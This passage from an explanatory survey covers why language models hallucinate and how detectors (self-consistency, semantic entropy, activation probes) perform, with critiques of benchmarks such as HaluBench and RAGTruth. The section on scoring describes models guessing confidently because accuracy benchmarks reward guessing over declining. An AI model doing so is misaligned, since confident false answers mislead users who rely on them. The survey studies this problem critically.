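Suzuki and colleagues object that the number of inputs on which a model fails matters less than how often people enter them. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others fails on infinitely many inputs, yet it gives a wrong answer slightly less than once in a million queries.

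They prove that, with enough training examples, training can push this probability as close to zero as anyone wants, whatever the ground truth is. The examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions users will ask, and every answer in them must be acceptable. To know in advance how many examples are enough, a developer also needs some bound on how often long inputs occur.

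The proof relies on a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question in the training data with its answer. It repeats the stored answer when it gets the same question and returns an empty text for any new one. With enough training data, new questions become arbitrarily rare.

Collecting enough examples is impossible in practice. The number used in the proof grows exponentially with the length of the inputs that the program has to cover. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, roughly the length of "Is a shark a mammal?" Suzuki and colleagues also show that no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. For any method given too few examples, there is some ground truth and some distribution of questions for which its expected error rate is at least one half.

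They use the Rote Memorizer to show that the diagonal argument sets no minimum error rate, not as a design to build, and they expect regularities in real language to reduce the data required. If real models hallucinate too often, the cause must therefore lie in the data or the algorithms, including limits on computing time. Their theorem does not establish whether those can be improved enough.

A minimum rate does follow from other assumptions. Kalai and colleagues study base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, on a large collection of text. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they show that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities fit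 the training text well overall, which is the goal of this stage of training. Later training can teach the model to decline to answer instead, so this is not a minimum for every possible model either.

### Questions unlike anything in the training data

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, agrees with Ziwei Xu's team that hallucination is inevitable but rejects their reasons. He compares their proof to a tester who asks a model for 1 + 1 and, whatever it says, replies that the answer is something else. In his view, failing such a test is not hallucinating. He also points out that real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so a model could in theory memorise every correct answer, though the numbers above show that this would help little in practice.

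Bowen Xu's own argument starts from Suzuki and colleagues' first condition, that future questions resemble the training data. He accepts that errors can become rare where this holds. But he argues that a system for general use will encounter new situations and tasks, and that no finite experience guarantees that old patterns will continue. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day, concludes that it always will be, and is wrong on the day of its slaughter.

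He separates two kinds of hallucination on this basis. In false memorisation, a model contradicts something in its training data, and more training can correct it. In false generalisation, it extends a pattern to a new case where the pattern doesn't hold. He considers false generalisation inevitable. A model could avoid it by declining every new question, but then it could not work out 1 × 2 from "1 + 1 = 2" and "x × 2 = x + x".

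The argument shows that a model's answers to new questions are not guaranteed to be correct. This is a weaker claim than that hallucination is "inevitable", because an answer without a guarantee can still be right, and the argument does not establish how often such answers are wrong. Unlike the diagonal construction, though, it applies to a situation that real models face, since people regularly ask about events, papers and people that the training data did not cover.

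Bowen Xu applies the same reasoning to checkers. A detector that learns from examples of hallucinations must also generalise to new cases, so it will sometimes be wrong too, and using it only moves the problem from the model to the detector. An imperfect detector can still help. Hallucinations were much rarer among the claims passed by the invented checker in the first section, though it was far from perfect. But the detector must not make the same mistakes as the model, and it may share them if both learned from similar text.

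The objection is also weaker against checkers that look things up. A search of PubMed can find a paper from last week, but a detector that relies only on its training has no way to check whether the paper exists.

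## Whether a detector is possible in principle

The diagonal argument rules out a detector that is right whatever the truth might be, but a detector could still learn what is true from examples. Amin Karbasi, Omar Montasser and colleagues prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) that such a detector cannot succeed in general if it sees only true statements, but always can if it also sees false statements labelled as false. Both results use a lenient definition of success and concern whole models rather than single answers.

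### The detection game

Karbasi and colleagues represent the truth as a set of statements, K. The detector has a possibly infinite list of candidates for K. Each candidate is the set of statements that would be true if the world were a certain way. Another set, G, contains every statement the language model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains even one statement outside K.

The detector receives the true statements one at a time. They can come in any order and with repeats, but every one must appear eventually. After each statement, the detector can make finitely many queries of the form "Can the model output this?" and must then give a verdict of "sound" or "hallucinates" on the model. It succeeds if, from some point on, its verdict is correct and never changes. It doesn't have to identify that point, and it can take any amount of time to reach it.

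In the game, the examples contain no errors and computing power is unlimited. Karbasi and colleagues argue that this strengthens an impossibility result, since a task that is impossible under easy conditions stays impossible under harder ones. But the detector in the game cannot choose a statement and look up whether it is true, as many real checkers can.

### Detection is as hard as identifying the truth

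Karbasi and colleagues' main theorem is that, for any list of candidates, detection is possible exactly when identification is. Identification is a problem that E. Mark Gold posed in 1967, in which a learner sees the same stream of true statements and must eventually settle on the candidate that equals K.

If a learner can identify K, it can be used to build a detector. After t examples, the detector takes the learner's current guess and checks the first t entries in a list of all statements. It returns "hallucinates" if the model can output any of these entries that is not in the guess, and "sound" otherwise. Once the learner has settled on K, the detector no longer flags a sound model. If the model can output a falsehood, the detector finds it once t is also large enough to reach that statement in the list.

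Suppose instead that a detector exists. The learner crosses out every candidate that lacks a true statement it has seen. This eventually removes every wrong candidate except those that contain all of K plus some falsehoods. To remove these, the learner runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a model's output. The detector eventually rejects any candidate that contains falsehoods, just as it would reject a model that hallucinates. The learner always names the earliest candidate that survives both tests, and eventually this is K.

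### A case in which every detector fails

Let statement n be "The universe contains at least n stars." If there are exactly five stars, statements 1 to 5 are true and the rest are false. If there are infinitely many, all are true. The candidates for K are therefore {1, 2, ..., n} for each positive whole number n, and the set of all positive whole numbers. Suppose the model can output every statement.

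Suppose we show the detector statement 1 repeatedly. If this went on forever, statement 1 would be the only true one, and the model would be hallucinating because it can output statement 2. A successful detector must therefore give the verdict "hallucinates" at some point. As soon as it does, we switch to repeating statement 2. If this went on forever, K would be {1, 2} and the model would still be hallucinating, so the detector must give the same verdict again. We then switch to statement 3, and so on.

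The stream eventually lists every statement. All of them are true, so the model is sound, but the detector gives the verdict "hallucinates" infinitely often and never settles on "sound". The detector can avoid this only if it stops giving that verdict while the stream is repeating some statement n. The stream then repeats n forever, so K is {1, 2, ..., n} and the detector passes a model that hallucinates.

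The detector fails because any finite set of examples that fits an infinite number of stars also fits a finite number. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification requires each candidate to have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller candidate inside it also contains. The infinite candidate has none, because any finite set of examples whose largest number is m also fits the smaller candidate {1, 2, ..., m}. If we remove the infinite candidate, every remaining candidate {1, 2, ..., n} has a tell-tale, the number n, and the detector can take the largest number seen so far as the last true one.

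*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) adds that tell-tales must both exist and be available to the learner. Identification fails even for the collection of all regular languages, the sets of strings that a program with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. This is why Karbasi and colleagues call detection from true statements alone impossible for most collections.

"Impossible" means that no single detector is guaranteed to work for every candidate on the list, though a detector can still work for many of them. In the stars example, the detector that relies on the largest number seen is eventually right for every finite number of stars, and can go wrong only if there are infinitely many.

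Karbasi and colleagues give a mistaken example of an impossible case, though their theorem does not depend on it. They conclude that no detector exists when the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But if K is the multiples of 6, for example, the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far is always a multiple of 6, and it stays at 6 once 6 has appeared. The greatest common divisor therefore identifies K, so by their own theorem detection is possible. A version of the paper that corrects an error in another proof still contains this mistake.

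### What labelled falsehoods change

In the other version of the game, the stream includes every statement, true or false, with a correct label. Detection is then possible for every list of candidates. The winning procedure answers "sound" until the stream reaches a statement that is labeled "false" and that the model can output, and answers "hallucinates" from then on. The answer changes if and only if the model hallucinates, because the stream eventually includes every falsehood.

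The procedure is very weak because it ignores the list of candidates, learns no patterns and cannot detect a falsehood that nobody has labelled. The falsehood that exposes the model can appear arbitrarily late in the stream, and until it does, a model that hallucinates gets the same verdict as one that does not. In effect, the detector reads through a complete answer key, and the theorem does not include a way to obtain one.

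Karbasi and colleagues present the result as support for expert feedback, including the common practice of training models on people's ratings of their output. The support is loose because practical detectors, such as probes that learn from labelled errors, see a limited sample and must generalise from it, which the winning procedure never does. The paper's open questions include how many labelled falsehoods a reliable detector needs, how much computing it takes and whether detection still works when some labels are wrong.

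Labels also help only if whoever supplies them can tell true statements from false ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) makes this point with a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If a supervisor sees only the text of an answer and cannot tell whether it is grounded or fabricated, the supervisor gives the same feedback in both cases. Training then changes the model in the same way, so the model cannot learn to treat the two cases differently. The theorem does not apply to a supervisor who looks up a cited reference, because that supervisor has more evidence than the text.

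### A verdict on the model or on the answer

The detector in these theorems determines whether a model makes any false statements, and all the leading chatbots are already known to make some. It does not determine whether a particular answer is false, which is what a reader wants to know.

The contrast between the two theorems disappears for a single statement. A detector given only true statements can label the statement "false" until it appears in the stream and "true" from then on. This label is eventually correct for every possible K, so by the same lenient standard, one statement can always be checked without labelled falsehoods. But the method is useless, because a true statement that has not yet appeared gets the same label as a false one. Success "in the limit" is therefore a poor guide to whether a check works in practice.

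Imamura describes a similar case in mathematics. A program can search for a proof and a disproof of a statement at the same time, and answer "yes" if it finds a proof or "no" if it finds a disproof. It eventually answers for every statement that has either, but runs forever on a statement that has neither. A user who is still waiting cannot tell whether the program will ever answer.

### Two other impossibility claims

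Banerjee and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot detect and eliminate their own hallucinations, and that people must live with these errors. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025), they support this claim in two ways. They use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model cannot verify its answers because its training data are incomplete. They also reduce hallucination detection to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

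The appeal to Gödel is weak. His theorem concerns statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove. A gap in the training data is only missing information, which a checker can often look up.

The reduction to the halting problem leads to the same limit that the program q illustrated. This limit concerns claims about programs, not claims about drug approvals, for example. Similarly, Suzuki and colleagues point out that computers calculate plenty of useful mathematical functions, even though there are infinitely many that no computer can calculate.

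Nor does it follow that a model must hallucinate because it cannot detect its own errors, since it could decline to answer.

Karpowicz's own theorem treats a model's answer as the result of an auction in which the model's components, each with partial knowledge, compete to influence the text. An ideal auction would report the components' knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supplied, keep every relevant component involved and produce the best answer their knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the components achieves all four when the components compete over a fact they all hold.

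The theorem is about excess confidence, which Karpowicz says does not prove an answer false. A model can be more confident than its components justify and still be right. The amount of excess also depends on how one divides the model into components. Despite its title, the paper therefore does not establish a general limit on finding factual errors.

Karpowicz's result on evidence is more useful for checking. Karpowicz proves that, under certain conditions, a program can test whether a body of evidence implies an answer, using only the answer and the evidence. People must first choose and approve the evidence. The test would find unsupported claims, but it would pass a false answer if the evidence contained the same error.

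### Producing true statements and recognising them

Detection may be possible even where hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical basis for this by relating a base model's rate of false output to its ability to recognise valid statements.

They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are random but plausible false ones. The model acts as the classifier. It accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements and |V| is the number of valid ones. Then

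rate of false output ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual pretraining objective pushes δ towards zero.

Suppose a base model must answer questions about people's birthdays with a date. It knows the birthday of 80% of the people and always gives it. It has no information about the other 20%, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364.

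The model accepts only the right date for each person it knows. For the people it doesn't know, every date falls just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all, including the right ones, which make up half of the test items for these people. These people are a fifth of the total, so the model misclassifies 10% of the items overall.

Each person has one valid date and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364, or 0.3%. The model and the training text both have 80% of their probability above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality gives a false output rate of at least 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 364/365 of 20%, or 19.9%.

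The same threshold can be used to check the model's own answers. It passes every birthday that the model knows and flags every guess. Of the guesses, 364 in 365 are wrong, so the check has a recall of 100% and a precision of 99.7%. A model that gives false answers to almost a fifth of the questions can therefore be almost perfectly checkable. The example assumes that the model is never confident about a wrong date. A real model may be, and the inequality does not limit how often that happens.

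Good calibration does not guarantee such a clean separation. A model that assigns 75% confidence to every answer, and is right 75% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.5). Yona and colleagues simulated a less extreme case, in which a well-calibrated model gave false answers 25% of the time. Reducing this to 5% by withholding the least confident answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones.

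### Where the inequality applies

The link between a base model's errors and the share of facts that appear only once in its training text rests on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once roughly equals the chance that the next observation will be new. If the training text never mentioned a person's birthday, a base model can only guess it.

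Versions of the theory define facts differently. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no separate notion of truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. A later inequality by Kalai and colleagues allows any division of plausible statements into valid ones and errors, so errors can be defined as false statements.

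*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' work that *Nature* published in April 2026, discusses a case that the once-only rule does not explain. People usually mention a published paper in several places, such as its author's web page and other papers' reference lists, so few references should appear only once. Yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, a program with a database can easily check the references that a model struggles to produce correctly.

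The inequality also permits a finished chatbot that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know", though it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. In OpenAI's summary of the research, they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Xu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion partly because their basic definition counts most refusals as errors.

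### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models that can decline still guess because developers compare them on tests that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

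They illustrate the effect with two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. For t = 75%, the penalty is three points, and a model that is exactly 75% sure has an expected score of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 if it answers, the same as if it declines. Stating the penalty matters even when it is zero. When told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed far more often and was more accurate than o4-mini (21.8% versus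 20.2%).

The revised paper also tests whether scoring discourages the use of a hallucination check. The check has a model answer each question twice and decline if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Kalai and colleagues applied it to four then-recent models, again on SimpleQA. They published the share of correct answers and a net score that subtracts the wrong ones. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from these two figures.

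| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | about 28% | about 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | about 44% | about 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | about 47% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | about 30% | about 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, but it also removed between about 8% and 27% of the correct answers. Its performance is modest, though the tradeoff would be worthwhile for many uses. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowers every model's result, so a developer who selects methods by accuracy has a reason to leave it out.

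When the questions stated a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the check raised the scores of all four models. This supports the claim that accuracy scoring discourages checks. It is weaker evidence that such scoring makes hallucination persist, because the experiment changed the instructions and the scoring but did not retrain any model. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the instructions stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by declining every question.

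## Looking for signs of error in the model itself

Kalai and colleagues ran a check in which a model answers a question twice and declines to answer if the two answers conflict. The check needs no database, search engine or answer key. Other checks also need only the model, using the probabilities it assigns to its words, the confidence it reports, the variation among its answers or the intermediate values its network computes.

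Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, sort such methods by the access they need.

| Method | What the user needs | What the score measures | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probability of each token | How unlikely the wording was | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text only | The confidence the model reports | One short request |
| Self-evaluation | Probability of the reply "true" or "false" | How likely the model is to call its answer false | One short request |
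| SelfCheckGPT | Text only | Conflict between the answer and further answers | Five to ten more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text, and in some versions probabilities | Spread of meanings among several answers | Five to ten more answers |
| SAPLMA | The network's internal numbers, and labelled examples | Resemblance to known false statements | A small calculation |

### Probabilities and reported confidence

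The check that takes the least computation is to average the probabilities of the tokens in an answer and flag answers with a low average. But the average can hide a low probability for the one token that matters. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gave nine of them a probability of 95% but the year only 30%. The geometric mean, which is the standard average here, is still 85%. Low probabilities can also cause false alarms, because a model may put most of its probability on one fact but divide it among several ways of phrasing that fact.

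A user can instead ask the model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 1, or ask whether the answer is true or false and read off the probability of the reply "false". Either method takes one short request, but the assessment relies on the same training that produced the answer.

### Comparing repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model answer the same question several more times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. It then compares each sentence of the original answer with the new answers. One version uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that predicts whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

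Suppose the original answer is "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2015. Merck makes it." Of five new answers, four give 2019 and one gives 2015, and all five name Merck. A simplified version of the method scores each sentence by the share of new answers that contradict it. The first sentence scores 0.8 and the second scores 0, so the first is suspect.

Semantic entropy, from a paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "2019" and "It was in 2019" count as one answer. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is

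H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + ...).

Suppose seven of ten answers give 2019, two give 2015 and one gives 2018. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if all ten were identical, even if they were all wrong.

The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer. It is 0.80 whether the model finally replies "2019" or "2018", whereas SelfCheckGPT would find more conflict with the second reply. A strict grouping rule can also wrongly separate answers that agree, such as "December 2019" and "2019", because the first implies the second but not the reverse.

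The original tests of both methods are now dated. Manakul and colleagues used passages that GPT-3 wrote about people with Wikipedia biographies, and Farquhar and colleagues used models from the LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral families. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports that semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.79 at the time.

### Probes on internal activations

As a model reads or writes, each layer of its network represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each list contains 8,192 numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these lists.

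Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published SAPLMA, the best-known probe for false statements, in 2023. Its user runs the model on statements labelled true or false, records the activations at one layer, and trains a classifier to distinguish the true statements from the false ones by their activations. The classifier can then score a new answer in the same way. SAPLMA therefore needs labelled falsehoods, as does the detector that always succeeds in Karbasi and colleagues' theory. Azaria and Mitchell tested SAPLMA on two models that are now long out of date, using simple statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements.

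A trained probe takes little computing time to run. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that SAPLMA took about 0.1 seconds per answer with Llama-3.3-70B, while SelfCheckGPT, with ten further answers, took about ten minutes of computing on specialised chips. The paper also found that SAPLMA came close to its best performance with 250 labelled examples on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

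Some probes learn to predict semantic entropy instead of truth. They can be trained without truth labels and don't need repeated answers once trained, but at best they reproduce the entropy score, including its mistakes.

### Errors that a model repeats

Apart from probes trained on truth labels, all these methods measure some form of uncertainty. They can detect guesses, but they tend to miss errors that a model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong year ten times out of ten, semantic entropy is 0 and SelfCheckGPT finds no conflict. The model probably also assigns that year a high token probability and will probably label it correct when prompted to check it.

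A probe trained on truth labels could in principle catch such an error, but only if the model's activations for it differ from those for a true statement. If the model learned a myth from its training text the same way it learned facts, the activations may not differ.

Kalai and colleagues' check gives a rough idea of how common repeated errors are. Depending on the model, the check missed about a third to two-thirds of the wrong answers, mostly ones that the model had given twice. These shares probably overstate how many errors are fully consistent, because a guess can come up twice by chance. Asking ten times would expose more of these guesses.

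*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) also shows that agreement between samples is a weak guarantee of correctness. Cherif took 600 answers from four very small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and sorted them into eight equal groups by how well five samples agreed. In the group with the least agreement, 73% of answers were wrong, but so were 36% in the group with the most. Larger models would make fewer errors on these questions, so the result doesn't show how weak the guarantee is for a current model.

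Cherif also reports that wrong answers had lower semantic entropy than right ones, the opposite of what the method predicts, and suggests that small models converge on common misconceptions. The evidence is weak. Cherif reversed the scores before publishing them, so the reported AUROC of 0.53 was originally 0.47, close to guessing. On TruthfulQA, where misconceptions should have had the most effect, the original figure was about 0.55, slightly better than guessing. The strongest reversal came from a set of school science questions with only five wrong answers.

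### A re-evaluation of 22 methods

Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that much of the reported progress in detection comes from flaws in the test sets. They ran 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on eleven other open models. In their set-up, the prompts for four of the datasets include both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a detector can respond to differences in wording instead of signs of error.

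One of the four is *HaluEval* (2023), for which ChatGPT wrote false answers as instructed. To show the problem, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that uses no information from inside the model. It measures how many distinctive words the hallucinated answer shares with the reference answer. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on a medical set and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

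This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the baseline uses the reference answer, which a detector in ordinary use would not have. It shows that the label can be predicted from the wording, but it doesn't prove that any particular probe relied on the wording. A second experiment is more convincing. DRIFT, a probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed to track how activations change between layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the original format, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same kind of question.

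Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat the remaining two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as free of this flaw. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. Most methods that use no truth labels did far worse, including SelfCheckGPT (0.54), token probability (0.56) and self-evaluation (0.60). Hussain and Kantarcioglu call such methods near chance, which is accurate for these three but understates several others a little, since they reached 0.67.

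HaluBench may have the wording problem too. The text baseline scores 0.77 on it in the main results table, although a diagram in the same paper shows about 0.50. The supervised probes still beat the baseline by 0.14.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report conflicting results on RAGTruth. They state that every method falls between 0.43 and 0.57, and they present the dataset as an unsolved problem, but their table lists 0.78 for a method based on how much activations vary between samples and 0.39 for a probe called PRISM. Other results in the paper also conflict. For example, DRIFT's AUROC on the medical set is 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in a later one. Until someone explains these differences, the claim that all methods fail on RAGTruth is unreliable.

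### Answers written by other models

Both datasets have a more basic problem. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe them as collections of answers that the model generated freely. But the labels they used came with the datasets, so they apply to existing answers that the probed models had not written.

Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lynx* how they built HaluBench. For four of its six sources, they had GPT-4o change some of the correct answers as little as possible so that they conflicted with an accompanying passage. Another 10,000 of the roughly 15,000 items came from HaluEval, one of the datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu reject. In one HaluEval item, the passage places two skyscrapers in New York City and the false answer puts them in Albany. Only 900 items, taken from RAGTruth, contain answers that models wrote in the normal way.

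The score of 0.91 therefore mostly shows that a model's activations reveal errors that another model inserted on purpose while it could see the correct information. Marín argues that text written under an instruction to be wrong carries traces of that instruction. If so, a probe may learn to detect those traces, which real mistakes would lack. Marín instead had a non-expert answer questions from memory, which produced 212 wrong answers about as long as the correct ones. This avoids the traces, but the errors come from one person and may not resemble a model's.

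RAGTruth does contain natural errors. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2) answer questions from retrieved passages, summarise news and describe businesses from structured data. Two people then marked the hallucinations in each response. For 91.8% of responses, they agreed on whether there were any. None of the six models is among the twelve that Hussain and Kantarcioglu probed.

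Their experiment on RAGTruth tested whether, for instance, Llama 3.3's activations reveal a mistake in GPT-4's output. A poor result doesn't rule out detecting the mistake from GPT-4's own activations, because Llama 3.3 might have assigned a high probability to the right answer, or might never have made that mistake.

### Results on a model's own answers

Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by testing the detectors on answers that each model wrote itself. They compared 16 methods on 17 datasets, mainly with two Llama models and two Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across these four models. The first column averages the results on several question-answering datasets, the second covers the RAGTruth tasks with new answers, and the third covers one-sentence summaries of news articles.

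| Method | Question answering | RAGTruth tasks | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Token probability | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.68–0.77 | 0.54–0.73 | 0.59–0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI version) | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 |
| SAPLMA | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.57–0.67 |

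SAPLMA scores best of these six methods in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and task. On the RAGTruth tasks, it scores at least 0.70, compared with 0.46 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's experiment. This difference is consistent with the idea that a model's activations reveal its own errors better than another model's, but doesn't prove it, because the two studies also used different models, labels and samples.

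Even 0.78 is modest, since it leaves 22 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. SAPLMA did better when models had to call a software tool correctly, scoring from 0.86 to 0.93.

Semantic entropy does worse than plain token probability in all twelve combinations, although it takes several times as much computation. Li and colleagues drew only five extra answers per question, and more might have helped. Still, the result suggests that a more elaborate measure of uncertainty is not always better.

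The study also suggests that methods without truth labels can be useful. MIND, a probe trained without them, scored between 0.63 and 0.84 on the RAGTruth tasks. Hussain and Kantarcioglu reported a score of 0.51 on RAGTruth for their own reconstruction of MIND. A method's score can therefore depend on its implementation as well as on the source of the answers.

Li and colleagues' figures have weaknesses too. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers, so some of the apparent detection errors may be labelling errors. None of the more than 500 scores in their main table is below 0.50, although many are close to it and some should have fallen lower by chance. They may have reversed the scores that fell below 0.50, as Cherif did, but a user without labelled answers would not know which scores to reverse.

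### How a detector can score well without finding errors

If a test set mixes easy and hard material, a detector can score well just by telling the two apart. Cherif's 600 answers come from three datasets, in which 2.5%, 74% and 93% of the answers were wrong. Ranking the answers only by dataset would give an AUROC of about 0.91 on the full collection, while the best of Cherif's six methods scored 0.69.

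RAGTruth has the same property. GPT-4 hallucinated in 14% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 66%. Based on Niu and colleagues' counts, ranking each response by its model's overall hallucination rate would give an AUROC of about 0.74. Ranking by task type alone would give about 0.68, because descriptions of businesses contained hallucinations far more often than answers or summaries did.

A probe can easily detect the type of task from activations, which may explain some of SAPLMA's success on the RAGTruth tasks. Recognizing which model wrote an answer cannot explain it, since Li and colleagues tested each model separately. A fair test would compare a model's hallucinated and sound answers to the same kind of question, ideally to the same question.

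### Moving a detector to new material

In practice, a user wants to train or adjust a detector on one collection of answers and apply it to another. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested this by training DRIFT on each of their six datasets and testing it on the other five. The highest AUROC among the 30 combinations was 0.73, for training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench, which consists largely of HaluEval items. The other 29 scored between 0.31 and 0.60. Even when trained and tested on the same dataset, DRIFT scored lower in this experiment than in the main one (0.80 instead of 0.91 on HaluBench), so the change of dataset may not explain all of the shortfall.

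Thresholds have a similar problem. Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 on one dataset and applied it to the others. Averaged over the six methods, the F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.85. The high values are not evidence that the thresholds transferred well, because flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.85 and 0.96 on the two datasets with the most errors, and 0.05 on the third. The thresholds chosen on the two error-rich datasets gave 0.06, 0.82 and 0.85, which mostly reflect how many of the answers were wrong.

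To know a detector's error rates, a user therefore has to label a sample of answers from the intended use and test the detector on them. A published AUROC can help the user choose which detectors to try, but it cannot replace this test.

Published scores are also hard to compare because test sets differ in where their errors come from, which kinds of error they label, and the unit of text they label. In an illustration by Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the labels apply to characters, words, names or whole sentences, and on the metric used for each.

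Such differences affect the results above. HaluBench contains mostly planted errors and tests whether a passage supports the answer, even if the passage is wrong, while TruthfulQA tests whether the answer is true. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that SAPLMA scored 0.91 on HaluBench and 0.75 on TruthfulQA, but because the tasks differ, the gap does not show that SAPLMA is better at finding one kind of error than the other.

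### Models that outsiders cannot probe

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the networks behind their leading models. Their staff could run a probe such as SAPLMA on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but outside users see only the text and, with some services, token probabilities. Li and colleagues, Cherif, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu all tested open models, most of them much smaller than the leading ones, so their figures may not hold for the chatbots people use most.

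Outsiders can still ask a closed model for its confidence or compare repeated answers. Marín considers repeated sampling impractical for companies that process answers on a large scale, since it multiplies the cost of each answer. For a researcher who wants to check a few claims in a manuscript, ten more answers cost little, and a conflict among them is a good reason to look the claim up. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the claim is correct, because the model may be repeating an error.

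Another option is to have an open model read the closed model's answer, then probe the open model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu in effect tested this approach on HaluBench and RAGTruth, though they did not design their work as a test of it. SAPLMA scored 0.91 where most of the errors were planted and 0.46 where models had made them without being asked to.

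## Checking that a cited work exists

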